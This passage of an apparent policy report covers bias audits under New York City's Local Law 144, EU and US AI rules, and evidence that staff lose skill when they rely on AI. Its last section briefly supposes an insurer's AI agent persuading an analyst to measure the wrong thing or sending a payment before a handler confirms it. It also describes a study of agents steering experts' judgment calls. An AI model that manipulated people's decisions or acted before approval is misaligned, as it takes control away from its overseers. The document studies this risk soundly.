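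The insurer could copy most of this. Its board, rather than the head of claims, could choose the auditor and agree a fixed fee and a non-renewable term. The auditor should draw its own sample, and a second firm could regrade a few of the same claims. As far as anyone has measured, none of this is common practice, but it would cost little more than an ordinary audit.

### New York City's Local Law 144

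The best evidence on compulsory audits of AI comes from New York City, which began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law covers software that scores or sorts people who apply for a job or promotion. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in the city that it uses the tool.

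The department enforces the law but doesn't approve auditors. An auditor can't work for the employer or the supplier, have helped to develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. The employer can still choose the auditor and pay the fee. (The California bill AB 1405 takes a different approach, with a state register of AI auditors. A register would show who the auditors are, though not whether their work is any good.)

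The employer, not the supplier, is responsible for the audit. If the audit suggests discrimination, Local Law 144 doesn't require the employer to act, although other discrimination laws still apply.

### The impact ratio

The audit's main statistic is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool selects. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

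American regulators have long used a rough threshold, known as the four-fifths rule, to compare how often a tool selects people from two groups. If the lower selection rate divided by the higher is below 0.8, that is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove discrimination. If 100 men and 100 women applied and a tool gave each applicant a 45% chance of selection, the ratio would still fall below 0.8 about 15% of the time.

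If the tool produces scores, the auditor instead counts the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a disparity at the employer's own cut-off. Suppose 50 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants and 15 of them are men, the selection rates are 0.15 and 0.05, and the ratio is 0.33.

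The ratio also doesn't measure whether the decisions were right. A tool that picked applicants at random would score very well on it. Suppose two groups of claimants each submit 1,000 claims to the insurer, with 910 valid claims in each group, and the insurer pays only valid claims. If it pays 900 claims in the first group and 850 in the second, the impact ratio is 0.94, but it has wrongly refused 10 valid claims in the first group and 60 in the second. To detect this difference, the auditor has to establish which claims were valid, as in the graded samples described earlier.

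### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published under the law up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits. These came from 31 organisations and covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. This wide gap doesn't show how many companies broke the law, because some of that software may not score anyone and some of the companies may not hire in New York.

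In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Many of the other results are less reassuring than they look, because 83% of the audits were missing data on the race or sex of some applicants. In several audits, the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest.

Suppose another 60 people applied in the example above and the auditor doesn't know their sex. If all 60 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40/160, or 0.25, and their impact ratio would be 0.5. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 100/160, or 0.625, and the ratio would be 1.25, meaning women did better than men. So if all 60 were women, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.25, even though the published figure is 0.8.

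Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, and when they assumed the same mix of groups as among the other applicants, the share fell to 28%. The law's rules understandably don't let auditors fill the gap by estimating an applicant's race or sex, so the audit depends on how many applicants disclose this information.

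Some audits didn't use data from real applicants. The rules allow test data if there are too few real records, and 16% of the reports used it. The department set no standards for such data beyond requiring an explanation of where it came from. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores favour no group, so the results probably didn't reflect how the tool treats people.

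Employers that use the same tool can pool their data, so even an audit based on real records may contain very little data from the employer that posts it. Gerchick and colleagues found several employers whose reports had many identical results, apparently from the same analysis. A job applicant reading one of these reports couldn't tell how the tool had worked at the employer that posted it.

Auditors even calculated impact ratios differently. The law requires them to divide by the highest selection rate, so no ratio should be above 1, but 54% of the audits contained at least one that was. Reports were also hard to follow over time because some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

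### Employers that published nothing

Wright and colleagues studied the law from an applicant's point of view. In late 2023, they had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool, and only 11 employers had published both.

The study can't show that about 95% of the employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the department's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software, and only one would need an audit because it gives the score the most weight.

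Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and outsiders can't check that decision. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that the absence of a published audit doesn't show whether an employer has broken the law. The employer might not use a tool, might have decided that its tool isn't covered, or might have kept its audit private. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

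Employers have a financial reason to keep a bad audit result private. The fine for breaking the law is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year by Wright and colleagues' estimate, while a published ratio of 0.6 could be used in a much more costly discrimination case. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, yet only nine of the 386 published ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers hid bad results, but the numbers are what one would expect if they had.

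### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit (report 2024-N-6) that called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

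The department had reviewed audits published by 32 companies and found one breach. The state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches, concerning matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and where the results were posted. Some of these may not be actual breaches, and some companies may account for more than one, but a gap this large still suggests that the department's review was superficial. The department hadn't followed its own procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

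The choice of companies was a larger weakness. All 32 came from lists of employers with published audits, which researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled, so the review could not include an employer that had published nothing.

The department testified to the City Council that it hadn't received many complaints and would take an "education-first approach". The low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers obey the law, because most calls are misdirected and applicants seldom know that software has scored them.

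The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and consult the technology office. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to find out why complaints were so rare, to look for breaches that nobody had complained about, or to investigate fully the ones that the state auditors had identified. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' sample, so it would gain from stricter enforcement.)

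The department has since become more active under a new commissioner, Samuel Levine. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, which could help supply the expertise the department lacked. In October 2026, the department also proposed a rule that would stop companies from escaping liability under the city's consumer protection laws by blaming the technology they used. Levine's strategy relies heavily on enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The department's largest result so far, a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash, concerned delivery workers' pay rather than hiring software.

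The city has similar difficulties with its own systems. A separate 2026 state audit found that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026).

### The law in December 2026

Local Law 144 places its duties on the deployer, while the European Union's AI Act divides its duties between the deployer and the developer, which the act calls the provider.

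| Law | Duties on deployers | Duties on developers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs and tell the people affected | Manage risks, document the system, make human oversight possible, and assess the system before selling it | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices |
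| EU AI Act, other rules | Avoid prohibited uses and support staff in learning about AI | Avoid prohibited uses, and make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system | In stages from February 2025 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Obtain an audit each year, publish a summary and notify candidates | None | July 2023 |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, AI amendments | Avoid discriminatory effects in employment decisions and notify employees | Not addressed | 1 January 2026 |

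The high-risk rules were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July, postponed them by 16 months. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to technical standards that weren't ready and national authorities that weren't yet in place. The new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

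Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo argues that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and simply bought time. People who want stricter rules could object to the same delay for the opposite reason. Under the amended act, a high-risk system already in service before the deadline is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company could introduce a recruitment system in November 2027 and stay outside these rules for years. (A separate provision covers systems for public authorities.)

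The act's rules on human oversight are more specific than most of the policies Green criticised. Under Article 14, the developer must design a high-risk system so that its overseers can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard the system's output and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. These requirements are close to the conditions for effective review given earlier. But neither article requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch, and being aware of automation bias doesn't reliably prevent it.

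Deployers must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the Omnibus removed the requirement to ensure a sufficient level of it. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) notes that companies will in practice have to document their training but won't have to certify each person's competence.

The Omnibus also makes bias audits easier. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that any deployer may now process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary. Previously, only developers of high-risk systems could do this. The change could help European employers avoid the gaps in data that spoiled many of New York's audits, provided applicants agree to give the information.

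Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) adds that the EU's AI Office can now carry out inspections and demand information about some systems built on these models. This may eventually give deployers better information about what they buy, but it isn't a test of how a model performs on their own cases.

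Under the act, developers assess their own systems for most of the listed uses, and an independent body is needed mainly for some biometric systems. The list includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not claims for broken windscreens or burst pipes. If the invented insurer operated in the EU, its claims system would probably not count as high-risk, and most of the measures described in this report would be voluntary.

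In the United States, duties depend heavily on the state and the type of decision. The Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) points out that federal discrimination law applies to automated employment decisions just as it does to human ones. But in April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact, where a practice harms one group more than another, without proof of intent. New York State, by contrast, wrote disparate impact into its employment law that December. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* warns that employers there take a risk if they keep using a tool after a bad audit or never audit it.

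Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. Illinois doesn't require an audit, but employers must tell employees when they use AI in these decisions. By June, the state had circulated draft rules on how to give this notice, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Connecticut has also passed a broad law that covers hiring tools.

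Colorado passed an act in 2024 that gave separate duties to developers and deployers of high-risk systems, then postponed it in 2025. A deployer with customers there should check the current text, because summaries of the 2024 act may be out of date.

### What certification does not show

An organisation may also adopt a standard voluntarily, or because its customers ask for one. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023 by two international standards bodies, requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assess the risks of its AI and the effects on people, assign responsibilities, carry out internal audits and correct the problems it finds. To obtain a certificate, the organisation pays a certification body to read its documents, interview staff and check whether they follow the procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller checks in between.

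This can be useful to a deployer, because a certified supplier is more likely to have a record of which version of its model ran on a given day and a named person who handles reports of faults. But the standard doesn't set a maximum error rate, and the certification body doesn't grade a sample of claims. A supplier could hold a valid certificate while its system gets 20% of water-damage claims wrong, as long as it had assessed and documented that risk as its procedures require.

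The organisation also chooses what the certificate covers, which might be one office or product and not the claims system. Even if it covers that system, a supplier's certificate does not show whether the insurer's handlers have time to read the files. The insurer should ask for the certificate's scope, the list of controls that the supplier applies, and the supplier's latest test results. Only the test results are direct evidence of how often the system is wrong, and they come from cases other than the insurer's own.

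### Whether outside audits should be compulsory

The main argument for making audits compulsory is that deployers who audit voluntarily can publish good results and withhold bad ones, so the published results look better than the full set. Rejected applicants and claimants can't correct this, because each sees only one decision. Even Local Law 144, a weak law, produced enough public reports for outsiders to discover what was wrong with them.

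Opponents' first objection is the cost, which seems manageable for the insurer. Grading 400 claims a year would take an outside firm about 175 hours, while fully reviewing every claim would take the insurer's own handlers about 26,000 hours. But a small insurer with 500 claims a month would need about 375 claims graded for an equally precise estimate, so it would pay nearly 20 times as much per claim handled. This is a good reason to exempt small deployers or let them pool their audits, though pooling makes each one's own results harder to see.

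A more serious objection is that a poor audit can be worse than none. Gerchick and colleagues describe an audit that used only test data and presented its results on a dashboard, all marked green. Another auditor said tools had "passed" although demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. A supplier wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias. An employer that reads such a claim may stop looking for problems, much as an agency may accept a flawed algorithm because someone has promised to oversee it.

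Compulsory publication can also discourage employers from commissioning audits if a bad result increases their legal risk and a missing one seldom leads to a fine. Legislators could protect employers who publish and then fix the problem, but that might leave people who were harmed without compensation. One possible compromise is to protect employers only from penalties for the period after the audit, while they correct the fault, without affecting claims by people harmed earlier.

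How strongly New York's experience counts against compulsory audits depends on why the law failed. Most of its faults were in its design. Employers decided whether it applied to them, auditors could use invented data, and the city seldom checked. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to a central public collection, in a standard format, and keep old versions available. That would cost little and make missing and duplicate audits easier to spot. It wouldn't reveal employers who claim to be exempt, so the law would also have to define its scope by what the software does, such as scoring applicants, rather than by how much weight an employer says it gives the score.

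Nobody knows whether a better law would reduce discrimination. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether Local Law 144 has reduced it, increased it or only made it harder to monitor. It therefore seems sensible to start with large deployers and decisions that can seriously harm people, and to require the auditor to grade a random sample of the deployer's own decisions. The regulator should then re-grade a few of those decisions and publish how often it disagrees with the auditor.

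## Loss of skill among staff who rely on AI

Every audit described above needs people who can decide a claim correctly without the system. At the insurer these are the senior handlers, who decided thousands of claims before the system arrived. They might lose some of that ability after years of relying on the system, an effect researchers call deskilling. Their successors might never acquire it.

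In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why operators of automated industrial plants lose skill. Designers automate the tasks they understand well and leave the operator with the rest, including taking over when the automation fails. Taking over is harder than routine running, so it requires more skill than the old job did. But operators used to build their skill by practising on routine work, which the machine now does.

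Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant have skills from running it by hand, which later operators will lack. She also suggested that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

The insurer could end up in the same position. If handlers see only the 2,000 claims selected by a rule, they get the doubtful refusals and unusual flood claims but not the 8,000 easier claims from which earlier handlers learned what a normal file looks like.

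A loss of skill would also weaken review. In the earlier example, handlers caught half of the system's errors and wrongly overruled 1% of its correct recommendations, so review of all 10,000 claims left 296 wrong decisions. If they later caught only 35% of the errors and wrongly overruled 2% of the correct recommendations, 452 decisions would be wrong, more than the 400 without any review. The override rate would rise only from about 3.0% to 3.3%, which a manager could easily mistake for greater vigilance.

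### Three effects that are easy to confuse

People can do worse without AI for several reasons, and each needs a different test.

| Effect | What has happened | How the insurer could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | An experienced handler decides claims less well unaided than she used to | Compare her unaided results with her own from before launch |
| Skill never gained | A new handler has learned less than she would have without the system | Train some recruits with the system and some without, chosen at random, then test them all unaided |
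| Less effort | A handler could still decide the claim but gives up sooner | See whether her results recover when she has a good reason to try, such as a bonus |

Trattner (2026) warns against a related mistake in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, a proposal for studying what people retain after checking facts with AI. If people do worse as soon as they lose access to a tool, the drop measures what the tool was contributing, not whether they have lost skill. If the insurer's handlers get 3% of claims wrong with the system and 5% without it, and they also got 5% wrong before launch, their own skill is unchanged.

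### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Because the centres used it only on some days, the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

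The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced (226 of 795) and in 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Detection fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts, according to The Hospitalist. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI and found only this study.

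Nobody assigned doctors at random to work with or without AI, so something else that changed that winter could explain the fall. The mix of patients changed, for example. The later ones were slightly younger (a median of 59, compared with 62), which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the odds of finding an adenoma after AI arrived were 0.69 times the earlier odds. The ratio from the raw counts is 0.73, so the differences they measured don't explain the fall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks that unmeasured differences probably remain, which is plausible because the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

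The doctors' workload could matter more. Including those done with AI, the study covers 795 examinations in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, 74% more in roughly the same time. Busier doctors may hurry as they withdraw the camera, which is when they look for growths. Zhou points out that the study doesn't report how long withdrawal took, so readers can't check whether the doctors hurried.

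Another objection is that the secondary measures didn't fall significantly, which Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find hard to reconcile with a genuine loss of skill. The objection is weaker than it sounds for one of those measures, the average number of adenomas per examination. That average fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a 20% drop, which is about the same as the relative drop in the main measure. The interval around this estimate just includes no change.

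The result for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, is better evidence against a serious loss of skill. Doctors found 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after, but these growths are rare enough that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

The change was also oddly fast. These doctors had 28 years of experience on average and still did 47% of their later examinations without AI, so it is hard to see how their ability could have faded within three months. A change in attention seems more likely. An experiment by Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes travel less across the image when AI is on. Doctors who get used to waiting for the AI to mark something may keep waiting when it is off.

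A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
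|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after giving up AI than before it. Individually, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the effect may wear off. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on AI, since it didn't help them find more.

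The Norwegian study wasn't randomised either. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and about 17 months passed between their first and last phases, so ordinary progress could have hidden a loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds after AI were 0.93 times the earlier odds, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12, which overlaps with the Polish interval of 0.53 to 0.89. Together, the two studies suggest that a large and lasting loss is fairly unlikely, but a moderate or temporary one is still possible.

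### Experiments lasting less than an hour

Randomised experiments can separate the effect of AI from other changes, but most are very short. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of about 13 to 15 minutes, with a total of 1,222 people recruited online. About half could ask GPT-5, which had the solutions ready, for help with a series of problems. The researchers then took it away without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem.

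| Task | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group | Solved alone: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying answers. This removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group. When the researchers instead based exclusions on a test given beforehand, the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

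In that improved experiment, the 61% of AI users who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this result doesn't show that hints are harmless. People who had access to the AI but didn't use it solved 89%, well above the control group, although neither group had any help. This suggests different kinds of people made different choices.

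These results concern the few minutes after participants lost access to AI. They received the same pay however many problems they solved, so they had little reason to persist. A claims handler who has to answer for her decision has more reason to keep trying. The experiments also don't show that participants lost a skill, since the control group had more practice at solving such problems alone.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, investigated which kinds of AI use affect skill. They gave 124 people logic puzzles about putting six objects in the right order. In the middle part of the session, some participants could give up a small number of points to have a simulated AI reveal the position of one object. The researchers randomly assigned a low deduction, a high deduction or no AI, but participants with access to the AI decided whether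 to ask.

Only the comparison between those three groups is randomised. In the final part, without AI, the groups were equally accurate, but people who had been offered cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had never had AI and 87 for those offered expensive help. So cheap help seems to have made people slower later.

In the study, people who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help improved more, while the number of times they asked was unrelated to how much they improved. This fits the idea that AI does harm when it replaces a person's own reasoning. But the result is a correlation, and the experiment can't rule out that people who enjoy puzzles both work alone for longer and improve faster.

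Two other randomised studies looked at learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had programmers use an unfamiliar code library with or without AI. As Trattner reports, those with AI showed less mastery of the library afterwards, and how they used the AI seemed to matter. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school pupils GPT-4 during mathematics practice. Pupils with unrestricted access did better than pupils who never had AI while practising, but worse afterwards without it. A tutor version designed to support pupils' own work on the problem largely prevented this harm. Both studies tested skills that people were still learning, so they apply more to the insurer's recruits than to its senior handlers.

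### Evidence over months

Longer studies are fewer and mostly weaker. Trattner describes a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils over 30 months. After pupils began using AI, their homework marks rose, but their marks in closed-book exams fell and they also did worse in later entrance exams. Pupils did not start using AI at randomly assigned times, so the estimate assumes that the results of early and late adopters would otherwise have changed in similar ways. A randomised trial by Barcaui (2025), cited by Liu and colleagues, also found a lasting effect on undergraduates who had used AI for coursework.

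In another study that Trattner describes, Karny and colleagues gave people AI help with a series of linked decisions. The help improved their results at the time, and the researchers detected neither a later loss nor any learning that carried over.

None of these longer studies followed office staff who check AI outputs. The nearest evidence is self-reports from such staff. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Some worried that their skills were fading. They described learning less about a program when Claude took them straight to the fault, because they no longer read the surrounding code. One concern, which Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision", is that checking Claude's code takes the same skills that using Claude may erode. The answers weren't anonymous and came from employees of the company that sells the tool,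 so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

### When a skill can safely lapse

Not every lost skill is a problem. One engineer in Anthropic's interviews was sure that their coding skills were declining but said, "I just don't need them anymore!" People have made similar arguments about older tools. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. They also note that language models may differ from calculators because they take over the composition of an argument as well as the arithmetic. That suspicion is reasonable, but nobody has yet shown that this difference affects whether people lose skills.

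An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre argues that doctors' unaided skill matters even if AI finds more cancers overall, because a biased AI could make mistakes on a massive scale if nobody capable supervises it.

Patients can still gain overall if AI is on often enough to make up for doctors' loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose doctors detect adenomas in 28.4% of patients before AI arrives, 36.5% with it, and 22.4% when it is off. By a rough calculation, average detection then rises if AI is on for more than 43% of examinations. But the doctors in those trials may already have become worse at working without AI, which would make the AI look more useful than it is. If the 8.1 points should be added to 22.4% instead of 28.4%, detection with AI is only 30.5%, and AI must be on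 for at least 74% of examinations. If AI brings no gain in everyday practice, as many observational studies have found, any loss of skill leaves patients worse off.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation" in their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which has the same title as the Polish study. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and give more attention to other parts. A doctor who no longer has to watch every frame for growths could take more care to expose the whole surface of the bowel. They think this becomes unsafe only when an institution fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong.

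A skill can therefore safely lapse if the system is always available and nobody has to check or replace it. A calculator comes close to meeting both conditions. The insurer's system meets neither, because handlers are there to check it and the supplier could have an outage or withdraw the model.

The insurer can still apply the test to one skill at a time. Handlers need to recognise that an exclusion doesn't apply to a particular burst pipe, but they don't need to stay quick at subtracting the excess from a payout, since ordinary software does that exactly. Not everyone has to keep every skill. If the system one day handled windscreen claims without review, the insurer would need only a few people who could still grade them for the audit.

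### Scheduled work without AI

Airlines have long dealt with this problem. Pilots regularly use simulators to practise handling failures they may never meet in flight. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in suitable conditions, after it noticed an increase in handling errors.

It isn't clear which skills pilots most need to practise. According to Margondai and colleagues, Casner and colleagues (2014) found that pilots' manual skills held up fairly well, but their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next had faded. Budzyń and colleagues, however, cite a 2016 study in which heavy use of automation had weakened manual skills. Either way, practising only steering wouldn't be enough. The insurer's equivalent of practising only steering would be to make handlers write the refusal letter by hand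 while the system still chose the clause.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods with the AI switched off, in routine work or in simulation, and audit doctors' performance with and without AI separately. These proposals are sensible, but nobody has tested whether they preserve skill. The Polish study gives a reason for doubt, because its doctors already worked without AI on nearly half of their cases and their detection rate still fell. If the cause was reduced attention, more days without AI might not help unless doctors also got feedback on what they had missed. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to establish whether the effect is real before remedies are developed.

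Switching AI off can also harm the people affected by the decisions. If the insurer's handlers decided 500 of the 10,000 monthly claims without the system, they would get about 25 wrong at their old error rate of 5%, compared with 15 at the present rate of 3%. The insurer can avoid most of these extra errors by having handlers record their own decision on those claims before they see the recommendation, the safeguard against over-reliance described earlier. With 20 handlers, each would do this for 25 claims a month, which adds about four hours of reading if they would otherwise read only the summary.

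The recorded first decisions also give the insurer an ongoing measure of handlers' unaided skill. The measure is imperfect because handlers may not try as hard when they know the system's answer is coming, so the insurer also needs occasional tests in which no recommendation follows. It can use results from its trial before launch as a baseline, because handlers decided some of those claims without the system.

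Ordinary claims make an inefficient test, because handlers get so few of them wrong. The insurer would need about 1,060 claims in each round of testing to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the unaided error rate from 5% to 8%. If it chose difficult past claims, on which handlers used to be wrong 25% of the time, it would need only about 330 to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 35%. Each handler would review 16 or 17 claims, which would take about three and a half hours. The results would show whether the group had lost skill, but they would be too imprecise to judge individuals. The claims in each round have to be new to the handlers but as difficult as those in earlier rounds, so senior staff should prepare a large set and draw from it at random.

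### Training people who have never worked without AI

Practice may restore the skills of an experienced handler who has become rusty, as the Norwegian results tentatively suggest for doctors, but a recruit who has only ever confirmed recommendations never learned those skills in the first place.

Doctors disagree about how to train beginners. Pedersen and colleagues would give AI to trainees first, because the less experienced doctors in their study found more growths with it. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another letter about the Polish study, want trainees to have regular sessions without AI so that they learn to search the whole image themselves. These recommendations have different aims. AI may well help a trainee's patients today, but the Norwegian study had no group of trainees who learned without AI, so it can't show whether training without it would have made them better doctors.

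The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has tried to settle such questions by expert consensus. Its *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* sets out what doctors should know before they adopt AI, what their core training should cover and how they should stay competent. Levartovsky and Kopylov caution that guidelines of this kind are based on little evidence.

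Recruits also learn from their colleagues, and AI can change that without anyone planning it. Some of Anthropic's senior engineers said that junior staff now brought questions to Claude instead of to them. One regretted this but thought the juniors got better answers and learned faster. At the insurer, a senior handler who never heard a recruit's questions would also not find out what the recruit had misunderstood.

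The best evidence for any remedy is the tutoring experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which changing the AI's design largely prevented the harm. It suggests that a training version of the insurer's system should withhold its recommendation. The system could instead ask the recruit which clause applies, or point out that she hasn't opened the plumber's report. Because the experiment studied pupils learning mathematics, the insurer should treat this as a promising idea to test with claims handlers.

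Past claims settled by the insurer's senior handlers are good teaching material. A recruit could begin by deciding 100 of these alone, including many routine ones that she would no longer see at work, and then read the senior handlers' decision and reasons for each. At 13 minutes a claim, that takes about 22 hours, plus time to discuss her mistakes. Next she could decide live claims before seeing the AI's recommendation. She would join the normal review queue only after passing an unaided test on claims she hadn't seen.

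Managers should base that step on the unaided test, not on how well she does with the system. Wu and colleagues used people's mid-session results to predict how they would later do without AI. The predictions were too high for people who had used AI and too low for those who hadn't. A manager who compared two recruits by their assisted results could make the same mistake and promote the one who had learned less.

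## Loss of control to general-purpose models and their suppliers

Staff can keep their skills and formal authority but still lose control of what the organisation decides. At the insurer, an AI agent might persuade an analyst to measure the wrong thing, or send a payment before a handler has confirmed it. The supplier can change the model without asking. If other insurers use the same model, they will probably make many of the same mistakes.

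### Analysts who adopt an agent's preferences

People who hand work to an agent usually assume they still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* with 50 analysts experienced in causal inference (working out from data whether one thing causes another). Each analyst used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to judge whether an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommended extending or ending the programme.

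Along the way, the analysts faced four decisions that each had two reasonable answers. For each analyst and each decision, a coin toss set which answer the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. The agent had to argue honestly for that answer and, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, change its position if the evidence contradicted it. The table combines the options listed in Turner's (2026) *AI advice and expert judgment* with the results for each decision from Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*.

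| Decision | Options | Analysts who chose what the agent favoured |
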